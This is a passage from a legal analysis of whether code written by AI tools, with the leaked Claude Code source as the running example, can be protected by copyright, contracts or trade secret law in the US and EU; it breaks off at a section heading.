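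Allen's refusal to disclose his prompts weakens his case. If he argues that the picture expresses what he had in mind, the prompts are the best evidence of what that was. Without them, a judge has only the number of prompts, 624, which is irrelevant under *Feist*.

Allen is right that the picture is creative. The Office does not deny this, but objects that most of the creativity came from Midjourney. It also relies on *Meshwerks v. Toyota* (2008), which binds the Colorado court. In that case, the Tenth Circuit held that skilled and even creative labour does not guarantee copyright.

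The U.S. Copyright Office concedes in a footnote that the case does not concern newer models, released from early 2025, that let users edit an image step by step in ordinary language. There was no evidence that Allen's first 623 prompts had influenced how Midjourney handled the 624th, and at each stage he could only accept a whole image or try again. Many AI tools no longer work this way. Claude Code, for example, can change part of an existing file without altering the rest, so even a clear win for the Office would not automatically apply to Claude Code.

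The judge, William Martínez, does not appear to have ruled. As of June 2026, Law360's *Allen v. Perlmutter* page listed nothing later than the government's brief. When he does rule, the decision may not settle much. He is reviewing whether the Office acted lawfully on the information it had, and he could uphold the refusal simply because Allen would not exclude the Midjourney image. The government argues that if Allen wins, the court can only send the application back for the Office to reconsider.

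### Whether the rule reaches software

The decisions about non-human authors that the Office cites in *Allen* concern pictures, a garden and a book, not software. But there is little reason to expect an exception for programs, because the D.C. Circuit said that the Copyright Act requires a human author for "all eligible work".

The closest precedent is *S.O.S. v. Payday* (1989), in which a woman had told a team of human programmers what tasks her company's software should perform and how it should sort data. The Ninth Circuit held that she was not an author of the program, because describing what software should do is different from writing it. She did none of the coding and did not understand any programming language, whereas Anthropic's engineers can read, reject and change the code Claude writes.

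## Whether directing Claude makes a person the author of its code

Anthropic's engineers can read, reject and change what Claude writes. That makes them authors of the code only if they used those powers in a way that copyright recognizes. The argument that they mostly did not goes like this:

1. Claude produced nearly all the text of Claude Code.
2. Copyright protects only expression that a human determined.
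3. People who prompt Claude, write specifications for it and review its work do not determine the expression in its code.
4. Therefore, copyright protects almost none of Claude Code.

Some scholars go at least this far. Mark Lemley of Stanford Law School calls AI-generated code uncopyrightable "regardless of how it is made" in the abstract of a December 2026 paper, reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Lemley on the End of Software Copyright* (2026). The law professor Clark Asay argues more cautiously in *Artificial Code* (January 2026) that current US law leaves much AI-generated software unprotected.

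### How much of the text came from Claude

There is good public evidence that Claude wrote nearly all the code that Anthropic's engineers were adding in early 2026. The evidence is weaker for the leaked version as a whole, which may include code that people typed in early 2025.

If people typed only a tenth of the program, those lines could still be the most original part of the design, or they could be routine settings that any programmer would write in much the same way, and Anthropic would have to prove which they were.

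Lemley also argues that if a model reproduces another company's code from its training data, the user loses protection even for original material mixed with it. If the reproduced code is open source, he argues, most licences oblige the user to let others copy the user's own code.

Neither possibility supports a conclusion about all AI-written code. A defendant would first have to find copied passages in Claude Code. Open source licences also depend on copyright, and the Free Software Foundation Europe's *Copyrightability of LLM-generated code* (2026) explains that nobody can impose licence terms on software that is not copyrightable. Many open source licences, including the MIT licence, let companies use the code in closed products. Lemley's conclusion therefore depends mainly on what happens when the model composes the code itself.

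### Whether the expression must come from a human

Anthropic has little room under US law to dispute the human authorship requirement. In *AI has no copyright?*, the law academic Andres Guadamuz (2026) questions how much people should infer from that requirement. He describes the belief that AI works have no copyright as close to an article of faith, based largely on *Thaler*, *Zarya of the Dawn* and *Théâtre D'opéra Spatial*, three American disputes that didn't involve software.

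Guadamuz also worries about the consequences. He cites reports that AI generates 75 percent of Google's new code and about 80 percent of OpenAI's, and an estimate that it generates around half of all new code. If none of that code has copyright, he argues, one of the world's most profitable industries is now in the public domain, even though licences, mergers and company valuations are based on the assumption that it isn't. He suggests that existing law can already accommodate AI-written code. If it can't, either a great deal of software is unprotected or the law has to change.

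This is a reason to expect courts to be reluctant to accept Lemley's conclusion, but it does not show that a person determined the expression in any particular program. Guadamuz also overstates the effect, because code that people wrote before they had AI tools keeps its copyright.

The industry may also need copyright less than he assumes. *Panel 5* (2026), notes from a Berkeley copyright symposium, records a talk by Jule Sigall, formerly of Microsoft, on how much copyright has mattered to software executives. Sigall rated its importance as high in the 1980s, when companies sold copies of programs, and low in the 2010s, when they could control customers through platforms and cloud services. Another participant, Cathy Gellis, asked whether those later businesses would have worked without copyright in the background, which nobody has tested.

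The U.S. Copyright Office agrees with Guadamuz that existing principles are flexible enough to deal with AI, but applies them more strictly than he would like. It asks whether a human determined sufficient expressive elements, and Anthropic might still meet that test. A program's expression includes its structure as well as its individual lines, so an engineer might determine some of a module's expression by deciding its structure, even if Claude writes every line.

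### Whether prompts and review determine expression

The case against treating prompts as authorship starts from the distinction between ideas and expression. Until recently, someone with an idea for a program had to write the code or get another person to write it. Now, as FSFE points out, a person can supply only the idea and have a model write the code.

Before he declared the end of software copyright, Mark Lemley (2024) predicted in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* that creativity would increasingly consist of asking the right questions. He expected this to strain the distinction between ideas and expression. An engineer's best contribution to a program might then be a question, which copyright does not protect.

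In *The algorithmic muse and the public domain*, Ezieddin Elmahjub (2025) bases the same conclusion on how models work. Elmahjub compares a prompt to the initial condition of a random process. One prompt can lead to many different outputs, so the user's intention does not cause the particular expression that appears. Elmahjub would still protect a person's own creative contributions to an AI-generated work.

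The argument from randomness is less persuasive for code than for pictures. An engineer can write automated tests and have Claude revise a module until it passes them all. This makes the module's behaviour fairly predictable, although Claude still chooses how to write it.

Allen's comparison of AI to a camera also has support in the debate over software. *Vibe Coding Adds More Cracks to Software's Thin Copyright Shield* (Jahner, 2026) quotes the lawyer Marsha Gentner, who argues that programmers, like photographers, make choices when they create and incorporate AI-produced code. Another lawyer, Susan Goldsmith, told Jahner that the "jury is out" on whether directing AI can amount to authorship, but that so far the answer seems to be no.

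The camera comparison helps some engineers more than others. A photographer's choice of angle and framing is visible in the photograph, and an engineer's choice of how to divide a module is visible in the code if Claude follows it. An engineer who only describes what the module should do has made no such choice.

Edward Lee, who filed a brief supporting Allen, has a better objection. In *Copyright Office Report on Authorship & AI (PDF)* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2025), he welcomed the Copyright Office's willingness to protect human selection and editing of AI output, but denied that anyone can separate them from repeated prompting.

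Coding agents illustrate his point. An engineer might tell Claude to keep four functions, merge two others and move the error messages into a separate file. This prompt determines what stays in the code and where it goes, much as an editor's marks do on a manuscript. The same engineer might then type "make it faster" and leave Claude to work out how. A rule about "prompts alone" treats both instructions alike, although only the first specifies anything about the code's form.

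Approving the result adds much less. Professor Daniel Gervais told the Copyright Office that someone who goes to a gallery looking for a picture of an elephant at sunset, and finds one, does not become its author. An engineer who runs the tests and merges the code has checked it more carefully than the gallery visitor checked the picture, but has not added any expression either.

So the claim that prompting and review never determine expression is too strong. General requests and simple approval don't determine it, but at least some instructions that fix the code's wording or arrangement do, provided that copyright can protect what they fix.

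### When a precise specification describes only function

Writing an exact specification often doesn't make an engineer the author of the code, even if it leaves Claude little to decide, because the details that engineers specify tend to be functional.

Charles Duan writes in *What Is Copyrightable in Software?* (2026) that copyright law's treatment of programs has been "internally inconsistent" for five decades. One way courts handle this inconsistency is the merger doctrine, which holds that if an idea can be expressed in only a few ways, copyright protects none of them. At a symposium, Berkeley law professor Pamela Samuelson described merger as one of several doctrines that courts combine in software cases (*Panel 5*).

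Suppose an engineer wants Claude Code to check with the user before it deletes files. The prompt "add a safety check for deletions" leaves Claude to decide nearly everything. A more careful engineer might specify that the code must:

- refuse to delete anything outside the project folder;
- ask the user about every other deletion;
- wait 30 seconds for an answer, and treat silence as a refusal.

The careful engineer has determined far more about the result, but only about how the program behaves. A competitor could write a program that follows the same rules without infringing. Claude still chose the function names, the comments and the code's layout.

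A large set of automated tests could specify what a program must do in thousands of situations and still not determine any line of its code.

Engineers could instead specify things that make no difference to the computer, such as names, comments, the wording of messages, and some of the divisions between files. Those choices are more likely to count as expression, but many people use Claude because they don't want to make them.

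Copyright doesn't protect what human-written code does either, so an engineer who types out the deletion check by hand has no copyright in its rules. But the dozens of small choices they make while typing can together be original enough to protect. When Claude writes the check, it makes most of those choices, and nobody can claim copyright in them. An engineer who delegates the writing therefore gives up the part of programming that copyright protects most easily, even if they do all the difficult thinking.

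A large module usually has several workable designs, so an engineer who specifies one of them in detail may determine the module's structure as well as its function. That would support a much stronger claim to authorship than the specification's length would.

### Five modules made in different ways

Suppose an Anthropic engineer contributes five modules to a program, each 500 lines long.

| Module | What the engineer did | What copyright probably protects |
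|---|---|---|
| Permission dialogue | Typed every line | The code, apart from its functional elements |
| Rate limiter | Typed one line asking for it and accepted the result | Nothing |
| Session memory | Wrote a detailed design, which Claude turned into code | Original wording and structure carried over from the design |
| File search | Had Claude write it, then rewrote 200 lines and reorganized the rest | The rewritten lines, and perhaps the new organization |
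| Status display | Asked for four drafts and used the third unchanged | Nothing |

The permission dialogue is ordinary human-written software, and AI does not complicate it.

The example of the rate limiter, which restricts how many requests a program can send in a given time, is based on one from Evren. In her version, a developer asks for the module in one line. Claude Code plans the approach, writes five files and goes through three versions, and then the developer reviews, tests and merges the result. Evren says no court has settled whether this makes the developer an author, but her own answer is "probably no" for code a person accepts without changes. Even Lee has told the Copyright Office that a prompt of one or two words is unlikely to be enough for authorship.

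The session memory is the hardest case. The design document has its own copyright if the engineer wrote it, but that copyright does not automatically extend to code based on the document. If the document specified dozens of names, the exact wording of messages and a distinctive division into files, and Claude kept them all, the engineer's expression would be visible in the code, much as Kashtanova's drawing of a mask with roses remained visible in the AI-generated image. If the document described only what the module should remember and when, the code is probably no better protected than the rate limiter.

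The file search module contains 200 lines that the engineer wrote and 300 that Claude wrote. Copyright can protect the engineer's lines if they are creative, but is unlikely to if they are bug fixes that any competent programmer would have made the same way. Claude's lines remain unprotected on their own, although the engineer might have a copyright in how the module combines them with the rest.

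For the status display, the engineer only picked one of the four drafts, and the Copyright Office does not regard picking a single output as creative. The engineer would have a better claim after combining many small pieces of all four drafts into a new version. Combining two or three pieces would probably not be enough, since the Office generally will not register a compilation with so few elements.

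Claude wrote 1,800 of these 2,500 lines, or 72 percent. A court could not use that figure to determine how much of the program copyright protects, because the figure would be the same whether the session memory design contained a lot of original structure or described only behaviour.

Sorting real code in this way would be laborious. The Copyright Office requires people who register a work to disclose its AI-generated parts and exclude them from their claim. At the Berkeley symposium, Asay called this unworkable for software. Robert Brauneis replied that the form does not ask which lines AI generated, so an applicant can disclose the use of AI and work out the details later. That makes registration easier, but the owner would still face the problem when suing somebody for copying particular files.

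### Lee's case for protecting the arrangement

In his essay *Vibe Coding Authorship* (abstract reproduced by beSpacific), Lee argues that courts should treat people as authors if they use vibe coding to make an original selection and arrangement of elements, even if nobody typed any of the code. The elements could be the modules in a program's architecture, or the images and sounds it produces when it runs.

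Copyright has long protected compilations in this way, and it covers the arrangement of unprotected pictures in Kashtanova's comic. Lee applies the same reasoning to a program made of unprotected modules. On this view, Anthropic could have a copyright in the program even if Cherny is right that Claude wrote 100 percent of the code.

Lee nevertheless warns in *Have businesses, AI engineers finally stopped boasting about their 100% vibe coded* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) that companies boasting of fully vibe-coded programs may destroy their claim to copyright and have no basis for takedown notices. He is probably predicting what would happen under the Copyright Office's approach, which he rejects. Even under his own approach, such boasts would make it harder to convince a judge that people had arranged anything.

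Several practising lawyers also expect arrangement to matter. Avery Williams told Jahner that decisions about how to fit AI-written code into a larger program could support copyright. Freire lists selection, arrangement, revision, curation, testing and integration among the human choices that could count. Testing is a weak basis for copyright, because checking whether code works adds no expression to it.

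One objection to Lee's proposal is that a program's architecture is largely functional. Modules are connected because one needs another to do its job, and changing the connections can break the program, whereas a comic's author chooses the order of its pages for readers. Anthropic's best reply would be to point to choices that efficiency did not dictate, such as how its engineers divided the code among nearly 2,000 files and grouped them into folders. Its choice of tools for the agent is weaker evidence, since a list of features is close to a product idea.

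It is also unclear who arranged the code. Claude Code can plan a module before writing it, as it does in Evren's example. If Claude proposed the folder structure and an engineer approved it, the engineer has no better claim to the arrangement than to code they accepted without changes. A court would need evidence of which choices people made.

Lee's proposal is still the most promising argument for a program with little human-written text. It relies on a kind of authorship that courts already recognize and does not require them to treat a request as expression. But it protects only people who made the structural decisions, so some AI-written software would still face the consequences that worry Guadamuz.

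Lee argues that this limit is useful because it would encourage businesses to employ human creators instead of automating programming completely. That seems optimistic, since he accepts that the resulting copyright would be thin, and a company might save more by automating than it would lose by giving up such a weak right.

Lee suggests that Congress consider a limited sui generis right, designed specifically for vibe-coded programs, if thin protection proves inadequate. Samuelson's experience is a reason for caution. She told the symposium that she had been wrong to prefer a special right for software, because copyright had worked well and provided a stable international standard. But courts developed that standard for programs that people wrote, so its success does not show that it will work as well for code that Claude writes.

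### The English prompts inside Claude Code

The system prompts in the leaked archive differ from the prompts that Anthropic's engineers typed while building the program. The system prompts are part of the finished work, and anyone who copies the archive copies their text.

Copyright can protect a system prompt that a person wrote with some creativity, much as it protects a paragraph in a manual. Anthropic could claim copyright in the prompt itself even if prompting a model does not make the prompter the author of the output. Copyright in the prompt does not extend to that output.

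A defendant could argue that a system prompt is functional because its purpose is to control a machine. That argument is somewhat persuasive for a short command that could hardly be worded differently, but less so for several paragraphs of English, whose instructions could usually be worded in many ways. Even if the prompt is protected, a competitor could use the same instructions in different words.

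The long prompts may therefore be easier to protect than much of the code around them, provided that people wrote them. Anthropic's staff have not made clear who did. A system prompt that Claude drafted and an engineer approved would not have a human author, even though it is in English.

### Copying everything compared with rewriting it

A complete copy of the leaked archive reproduces every line of code, every prompt, and the exact arrangement of the files. If a person wrote some original text in the archive, Anthropic would not need Lee's theory against somebody who posted a complete copy. The copyright in that text would be enough, unless a defence such as fair use applied.

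The theory matters if Anthropic cannot identify such text. If Anthropic could prove that its engineers chose an original arrangement for the program as a whole, even a thin copyright in that arrangement should cover a verbatim copy of the archive. Freire likewise thinks Anthropic has a strong basis for claiming that complete copies infringe its rights in the human-authored elements.

Somebody who posted only a few of Claude's files would probably not infringe the same copyright, because they would have taken very little of the overall arrangement. If Anthropic's claim rested on how its engineers organized nearly 2,000 files, copying ten of them would be more like reprinting a few of Kashtanova's pictures without the rest of the comic.

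A Python rewrite is also unlikely to be virtually identical to the original, because its wording is different and its author may have divided it into different files. A thin copyright in the arrangement of the TypeScript files would probably not cover it, even if it follows the original's general architecture. Anthropic would need a broader copyright in some human-written part, and proof that the rewrite copied expression from that part. System prompts could provide both, because translating a program from TypeScript into Python doesn't require changing its English text. If the rewriter kept long human-written prompts unchanged, Anthropic could claim that those passages infringe, even if the rest of the new program does not.

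## Who owns AI-written code, and what contracts and trade secrecy protect

If people contributed original expression to AI-written code, the copyright in that expression may belong to the person who prompted the model, but that person's employer, the company that supplies the model, and programmers whose older code the model reproduced could also have claims. Trade secret law and contracts can protect code even without copyright, because neither requires a human author.

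### Users and model suppliers

Anthropic and OpenAI don't claim ownership of the code their customers generate. Under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, which cover businesses and developers, a customer "owns its Outputs" and Anthropic assigns to the customer its "right, title and interest (if any)" in them. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a similar assignment for individuals. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), users "own the Output" and receive OpenAI's rights in it, "if any".

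The words "if any" are there because the supplier may have nothing to assign. Its staff built the model, but they did not choose the wording of a particular customer's function. A contract can transfer a copyright only if one already exists. Similarly, if I sign over to you whatever interest I have in my neighbour's house, you get nothing, because I have none.

The ownership clauses also apply only "as between" the supplier and the user. They prevent OpenAI from claiming a user's program, but they don't bind a third company that copies it, because that company never agreed to them. Two companies can't bind third parties by contract the way Congress did through copyright law. *AI-developed software*, an article from the Italian law firm Canella Camaiora, likewise treats ownership of the output and the existence of an exclusive right as separate questions.

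Two users may own nearly identical code. OpenAI warns that its output may not be unique, and when it assigns output to one user, the assignment doesn't cover what other users receive. If two start-ups ask for a rate limiter and get almost the same module, neither can use OpenAI's terms to stop the other from using it.

### Employers and freelancers

Under the work-for-hire doctrine, any copyright in an employee's work belongs to the employer, and Evren considers it settled that using an AI tool doesn't change this. If an engineer rewrites Claude's draft at work, the employer owns any copyright in the new lines, just as it would if the engineer had written a whole module by hand.

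Employment contracts often go further than the doctrine. Evren warns that clauses covering anything an employee makes with company-licensed tools could reach a side project. She describes a developer in San Francisco who used Claude Code at work and for a fitness app he built on evenings and weekends. His employer claimed the app, arguing that Claude had access to the company's open files and that its output was therefore derived from them.

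Evren rejects that argument because having a file open nearby does not make new code an adaptation of it. But she thinks a broad enough clause could still make the claim look valid. Even then, the employer might gain only the files, with no copyright in the parts that lack a human author.

Freelancers usually keep their copyrights unless they sign them away. In *Community for Creative Non-Violence v. Reid*, the Supreme Court ruled that the sculptor was not an employee, so the organization that commissioned the sculpture was not automatically its author. A company that pays a freelancer to build software with Claude should get a signed assignment of whatever the freelancer contributes.

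### Authors whose code the model reproduces

Models sometimes reproduce passages from the code they were trained on. The original programmer keeps the copyright in such a passage, and the model's supplier cannot assign it to the user. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) warn that code from Codex, its programming agent, "may be subject to third party licenses", including open source licenses.

Companies worry most about copyleft licences, such as the GPL. Anyone who distributes software based on GPL code must release their own source code under the same licence. Evren says that not knowing where the code came from is no defence. She says the risk comes from long verbatim passages, not from code that only works like the original.

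A developer usually can't tell by reading Claude's output whether it contains such a passage, so Evren recommends software that compares a program with known open source code. *Doe v. GitHub*, a lawsuit over whether GitHub's Copilot assistant reproduces licensed code without attribution, was still before the Ninth Circuit in April 2026. The district court had dismissed most of the claims.

Suppliers accept part of this risk for business customers. Anthropic promises to defend commercial customers if somebody sues them over Claude's output, and to pay any judgment. But the promise excludes claims arising from the customer's changes to the output, or from combining it with technology from elsewhere. Most code ends up in a larger program, so customers could easily end up in disputes over those exceptions. OpenAI makes similar exceptions and also excludes customers who ignored its citation or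 filtering features.

Anthropic does not promise to defend consumers, although Evren describes them as having a narrower version of the protection above. Consumers also agree to cover Anthropic's losses if they break the terms.

### Anthropic as supplier, user and employer

Anthropic supplies Claude, uses it to write Claude Code, and employs the engineers who prompt it. Anthropic therefore doesn't need another AI supplier to assign it rights in the code, and the work-for-hire doctrine gives it any copyright its engineers would otherwise have owned. The only other likely claimants are freelancers who never signed a copyright assignment and programmers whose code Claude reproduced.

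Anyone Anthropic sued for copying Claude Code would therefore gain little by arguing that another party owned the copyright. A better argument would be that nobody owns it, because Anthropic's three roles don't settle whether the code has a human author.

### What counts as a trade secret

Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let companies sue over stolen secrets in federal court. The definition in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021) covers most kinds of business and technical information, including programs and code, on two conditions:

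- the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret;
- the information is valuable because competitors don't know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

Neither condition requires a human author, so code that Claude wrote can be a trade secret just as easily as code that an engineer wrote.

State law offers a parallel claim. The California Civil Code's *Section 3426.1* (2023) uses much the same test, but its definition does not require the information to be hard to find out.

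A secret's owner can sue only for misappropriation. This includes acquiring the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or breach of a duty of secrecy, and using or disclosing it while knowing that it came from someone who acquired it that way. Under both statutes, competitors may discover the secret independently or by reverse engineering (examining a product to work out how it was made).

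Before the leak, parts of Claude Code's source probably qualified as trade secrets. The best examples are features that Anthropic had built but not released. *The Claude Source Code Leak* (The Innovation Attorney, 2026) counts 44 switches for such features, which would have shown competitors what Anthropic was planning. The original names and comments in the code were also valuable because they make the program much quicker to understand.

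Anthropic would have a weaker claim to anything people could already learn from the compressed program. Compression generally leaves text the program uses, such as system prompts, in readable English, so anyone who had downloaded an earlier version could probably have found its prompts.

Anthropic's terms forbid reverse engineering, but breaking them is not necessarily trade secret misappropriation. In *Aqua Connect v. Code Rebel* (2012), a software company accused a rival of downloading a trial of its program, reverse engineering it in breach of the licence, and selling a competing product. According to the National Law Review's *Reverse Engineering Software, Without More, Not Trade Secret Misappropriation in California*, the federal court held that this alone was not misappropriation.

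### When the owner discloses a secret by mistake

Anthropic would also have to show that its security measures were reasonable. It shipped only compressed code and normally left out source maps. But The Innovation Attorney reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its source in a similar way in February 2025, and argues that a second packaging error suggests a systemic failure. A defendant could also cite Cherny's admission that the team should have automated the release step better.

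The repeated error is a serious problem for Anthropic, because a company that doesn't take reasonable measures to keep information secret has no trade secret to protect against anyone. But The Innovation Attorney goes too far in treating accidental publication by the owner as proof that its measures were inadequate, since careful companies still make mistakes.

Older cases treated careless owners harshly. *EFF Question "General" 8*, Kornely's review of the case law, concludes that accidental disclosure generally ends trade secret protection unless it happens during litigation. The Second Circuit said this about a customer list in *Defiance Button v. C&C Metal Products* (1985). The Ninth Circuit, in *Chicago Lock v. Fanberg* (1982), quoted an earlier decision that listed accidental disclosure among the fair ways to learn a secret.

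Under the federal and California statutes, a person can be liable for using or disclosing a trade secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that it was a secret and that it had reached them "by accident or mistake". They must have known this, or had reason to, before their position materially changed, for example by investing heavily in a product that uses the secret. The Innovation Attorney overlooks this rule when it says that misappropriation always requires improper means at some point.

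If a competitor found the source map before anyone had announced it, realized that Anthropic had included it by mistake, and copied an unreleased feature, using that feature could be misappropriation. Downloading the package would still have been lawful, since Anthropic had offered it to the public. The competitor might reply that it found the file by looking for it, not by accident. Reading the rule that way would leave it with little effect when an owner publishes something by mistake, so I expect a court would be sceptical.

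A second competitor might have honestly believed that Anthropic had decided to make Claude Code open source. If it spent months building a product before learning the truth, it would have a good defence, because it had already changed its position. Few people could make that argument once Anthropic had publicly confirmed the error.

### After the code spread

The rule about mistakes protects only information that is still secret. FindLaw's *Confidential Trade Secret* concludes that a company that receives a rival's confidential memo after the memo has circulated online "can probably breathe easily". Even if the company knew about the mistake, the memo may no longer have been a trade secret when it arrived.

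California's appeals court dealt with a similar problem after programmers spread DeCSS, a program for unlocking DVDs that allegedly contained the industry's trade secrets. The program appeared online in October 1999. In November, lawyers sent 66 letters demanding its removal, and about 25 of the sites came down. By late December, at least 118 web pages in 11 states and 11 countries had displayed the program or linked to it.

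A trial judge ordered Andrew Bunner and others to stop posting DeCSS, worrying that thieves could otherwise destroy any trade secret by putting it online quickly enough. The appeals court reversed the order in *DVD Copy Control Ass'n Inc. v. Bunner* (Premo, 2004). Premo wrote that publishing a secret on the internet does not always end its secrecy, because competitors may never see an obscure or short-lived post. But people had "quickly and widely republished" DeCSS, so anyone interested could get it. Later republishers were not liable merely because they knew somebody might have obtained the secrets improperly.

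DeCSS took weeks to reach about a hundred pages, while GitHub users made tens of thousands of copies of Claude Code's leaked code within days. The Innovation Attorney adds that another host, Gitlawb, publicly refused to remove its copy. A court following *Bunner* would be unlikely to hold someone liable for reposting the code a week after the leak.

Anthropic is also a less sympathetic claimant than the DVD industry, which argued that somebody had broken a licence to get its secrets. Anthropic put Claude Code online itself, unlike the hypothetical company in Rowe (2007), which loses protection for its source code because the code appears on the internet despite its best efforts to keep it secret.

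Its best counterexample is a New York case in which a company called HMS mistakenly filed its trade secrets on a public court website, where they stayed for almost a month, according to JD Supra's *When E-Filing Goes Wrong*. The court refused to hold that this automatically ended their protection. But courts are more forgiving of mistakes made in litigation, and few people look for software in court filings, whereas thousands of programmers were actively sharing Claude Code.

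Anthropic could still have a claim against somebody who used the code before it became widely known. Premo quotes a legal treatise that supports court orders to remove a "head start" gained by misusing a secret, even after the secret becomes public. The hypothetical competitor that copied an unreleased feature before the announcement might therefore have to delay its own version or pay damages. Very few people may have used the code before the announcement, since it came early on the morning of the leak.

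The leak also revealed only one version of the program. Code that Anthropic has written since can still be secret, as can the version history and the engineers' session logs. Anyone who knows the leaked version can infer a lot about later ones, but trade secret law still protects what they can't infer.

### What Claude Code users have promised

Anthropic can also sue users who break their contracts with it. According to its *Legal and compliance* page, the commercial terms cover Claude Code users on Team, Enterprise and API accounts, and the consumer terms cover those on Free, Pro and Max plans.

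The consumer terms forbid people to use Anthropic's services to develop competing products or to reduce the services "to human-readable form". The second ban probably covers reconstructing source code from the compressed program, but it fits the leaked archive less well, because Anthropic had already supplied that code in human-readable form. A Pro user who read the archive and wrote a rival program without using Claude could reasonably argue that they hadn't used the services to do either.

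The commercial terms are broader in that they forbid customers to "reverse engineer or duplicate the Services", which include Anthropic's related tools. A business customer that rebuilt Claude Code from the leaked files could break that promise even if it used another company's AI. This is probably Anthropic's strongest contract claim, and it doesn't depend on whether anyone at Anthropic wrote the code.

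But the claim may not be worth much money. Under the current commercial terms, neither side can recover lost profits from the other for a breach, and damages cannot exceed the fees the customer paid in the previous twelve months. A customer that had paid $2,400 would owe at most $2,400, however much business the rival product took from Anthropic. Anthropic could still close the account or seek an injunction (a court order to stop). The consumer terms limit what Anthropic owes users but contain no matching limit on what users owe Anthropic. Changes to the commercial terms are not retroactive, so a dispute over the leak would depend on the version in force at the time.

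The confidentiality clause in the commercial terms doesn't help Anthropic much either. It excludes information that becomes public through no fault of the recipient, such as leaked code that a customer found on GitHub.

These promises bind only people who accepted the terms. A programmer who copied the archive from GitHub and had never used an Anthropic product would not be bound. It is less clear whether the terms bind someone who installed Claude Code from npm without creating an account. Anthropic's terms treat accessing its services as agreement, but US courts generally ask whether the person had reasonable notice of the terms and did something to accept them.

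Someone with no contract with Anthropic may still have made promises to another company. Gregg and Koustenis warn that feeding somebody else's code into an AI system can itself break a contract, whatever the output. OpenAI's users promise that they have all the rights they need to provide their input, so a person who gave Codex the leaked files may have broken that promise. Anthropic probably could not enforce it, because the promise was made to OpenAI.

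### How companies adapted in 2026

Law360's *'Vibe Coding' Pushes Cos. To Rethink Copyright Protection* reports that some companies were responding to uncertainty about copyright in AI-written software by documenting their engineers' contributions, keeping people involved in high-value projects, and relying more on trade secrets.

Gregg and Koustenis advise companies to record which AI tools they used, what they entered and how people reviewed the output. These records can support a claim of authorship and help show that the company did not take the code from somebody else. Canella Camaiora adds contracts with collaborators and the AI tools' licences to the list.

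Investors and potential buyers are another reason to keep such records. Most disputes over code never reach court, and Evren says the uncertainty matters most when somebody wants to invest in or buy a company. Buyers now routinely ask for AI-written programs to be scanned for open source code.

Human involvement in the most valuable parts of the code helps a copyright claim most if engineers write those parts themselves and leave the routine code around them to Claude.

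Trade secrecy makes the most sense for software that runs on a company's own servers, because customers never receive a copy. Claude Code runs on users' computers, so Anthropic has to give them the program in some form. Anthropic could move a valuable component to its servers, but a program that edits files on a user's machine needs some of its code on that machine.

Companies that rely on secrecy also have to be careful about what they share with AI suppliers. Anthropic treats commercial customers' inputs and outputs as confidential and may not train its models on them. Under its consumer terms, it may train on users' inputs and outputs unless they opt out, and in some cases even if they do. An employee who pastes secret code into a personal account could therefore weaken the employer's claim to have taken reasonable measures to protect it. Canella Camaiora recommends a company rule on which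 tools and accounts employees may use, and advises keeping truly strategic information out of prompts.

AI also makes secrets easier to discover independently, which trade secret law allows. A competitor that asks the same model to solve the same problem may get much the same code without seeing the first company's copy. The first company could not then use trade secret law to stop the competitor, even if it had kept its copy perfectly secret.

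## How Europe, Britain and China treat AI-written code

Copies of the leaked code ended up on computers in many countries, and American law does not govern all of them. Nearly every country has joined the Berne Convention, a copyright treaty under which each member generally gives authors from other members the same rights as its own authors. Each country's law generally determines whether a work has copyright there and what that copyright covers, regardless of whether the work has copyright in its home country.

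If a developer in Manchester put the leaked archive on a British server and Anthropic sued over the copying, an English court would apply UK law. It could find for Anthropic even if an American court had held that no human wrote the code, but its judgment would normally cover only copying in the UK.

Courts agree less about which law decides who owns a work. In *Itar-Tass v. Russian Kurier* (1998), the Second Circuit used Russian law to decide who owned articles from Russian newspapers, and American law to decide whether a New York newspaper had infringed by reprinting them.

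### What EU law asks of a programmer

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/24/EC* (2009), which sets software copyright rules for all EU countries, protects a program if it is "the author's own intellectual creation". No other test applies, so a court may not consider the code's quality. The author is the person or group of people who created the program, although a country's law may designate a company instead.

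Anthropic could argue from that exception that a company can be the author of a program no person wrote. This argument is similar to Thaler's about work for hire and has the same weakness, because designating a company as the rightholder does not satisfy the directive's requirement of an intellectual creation.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, tests originality by looking for "free and creative choices reflecting the personality of the author". Wolters Kluwer's *Author’s own personality reflected in works of applied art* quotes this phrase from the court's December 2025 ruling on furniture. The court applies the same test to useful objects as to any other work, according to the IP Helpdesk's *CJEU confirms that utilitarian objects are subject to the same originality requirements* (2025). For code, the question in practice is whether the programmer had real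 alternatives and chose among them for reasons other than technical necessity.

A programmer who uses Claude therefore needs to make choices of that kind, and the choices must show in the code. Telling Claude to retry a failed request three times isn't enough, because the directive excludes the ideas and principles behind a program. The Court of Justice held in *SAS Institute v World Programming* (2012) that copyright doesn't cover a program's functionality either.

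Design documents may help a copyright claim more in the EU than in the United States, because the directive counts "preparatory design material" as part of the program. The French law firm Dreyfus (2026) says this material includes functional specifications if they reflect genuine creative work. In a 2021 judgment quoted in Canella Camaiora's *AI-Generated Software*, the Venice Court of Appeal was stricter. It required technical language that would let a programmer start on the source code immediately, and disregarded documents that only explained what the program should achieve.

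Most requests to Claude would probably fail the Venice test. A design that sets out the modules and what each passes to the next might meet it, and someone who copied the finished code might then also be copying part of the design.

The Court of Justice does not appear to have ruled on whether copyright can protect AI output. FSFE cites a 2024 survey by the Council of the EU, which represents national governments. Most member states in the survey thought existing law was adequate. They accepted that wholly AI-generated work has no copyright, and that partly generated work can have it if the human input was significant.

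The European Parliament insisted in its non-binding resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026) that fully AI-generated content should stay unprotected by copyright, and asked for its public domain status to be clarified. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, replied in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that it was preparing a review of copyright rules, but did not respond to the request about public domain status.

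### The Prague and Munich rulings

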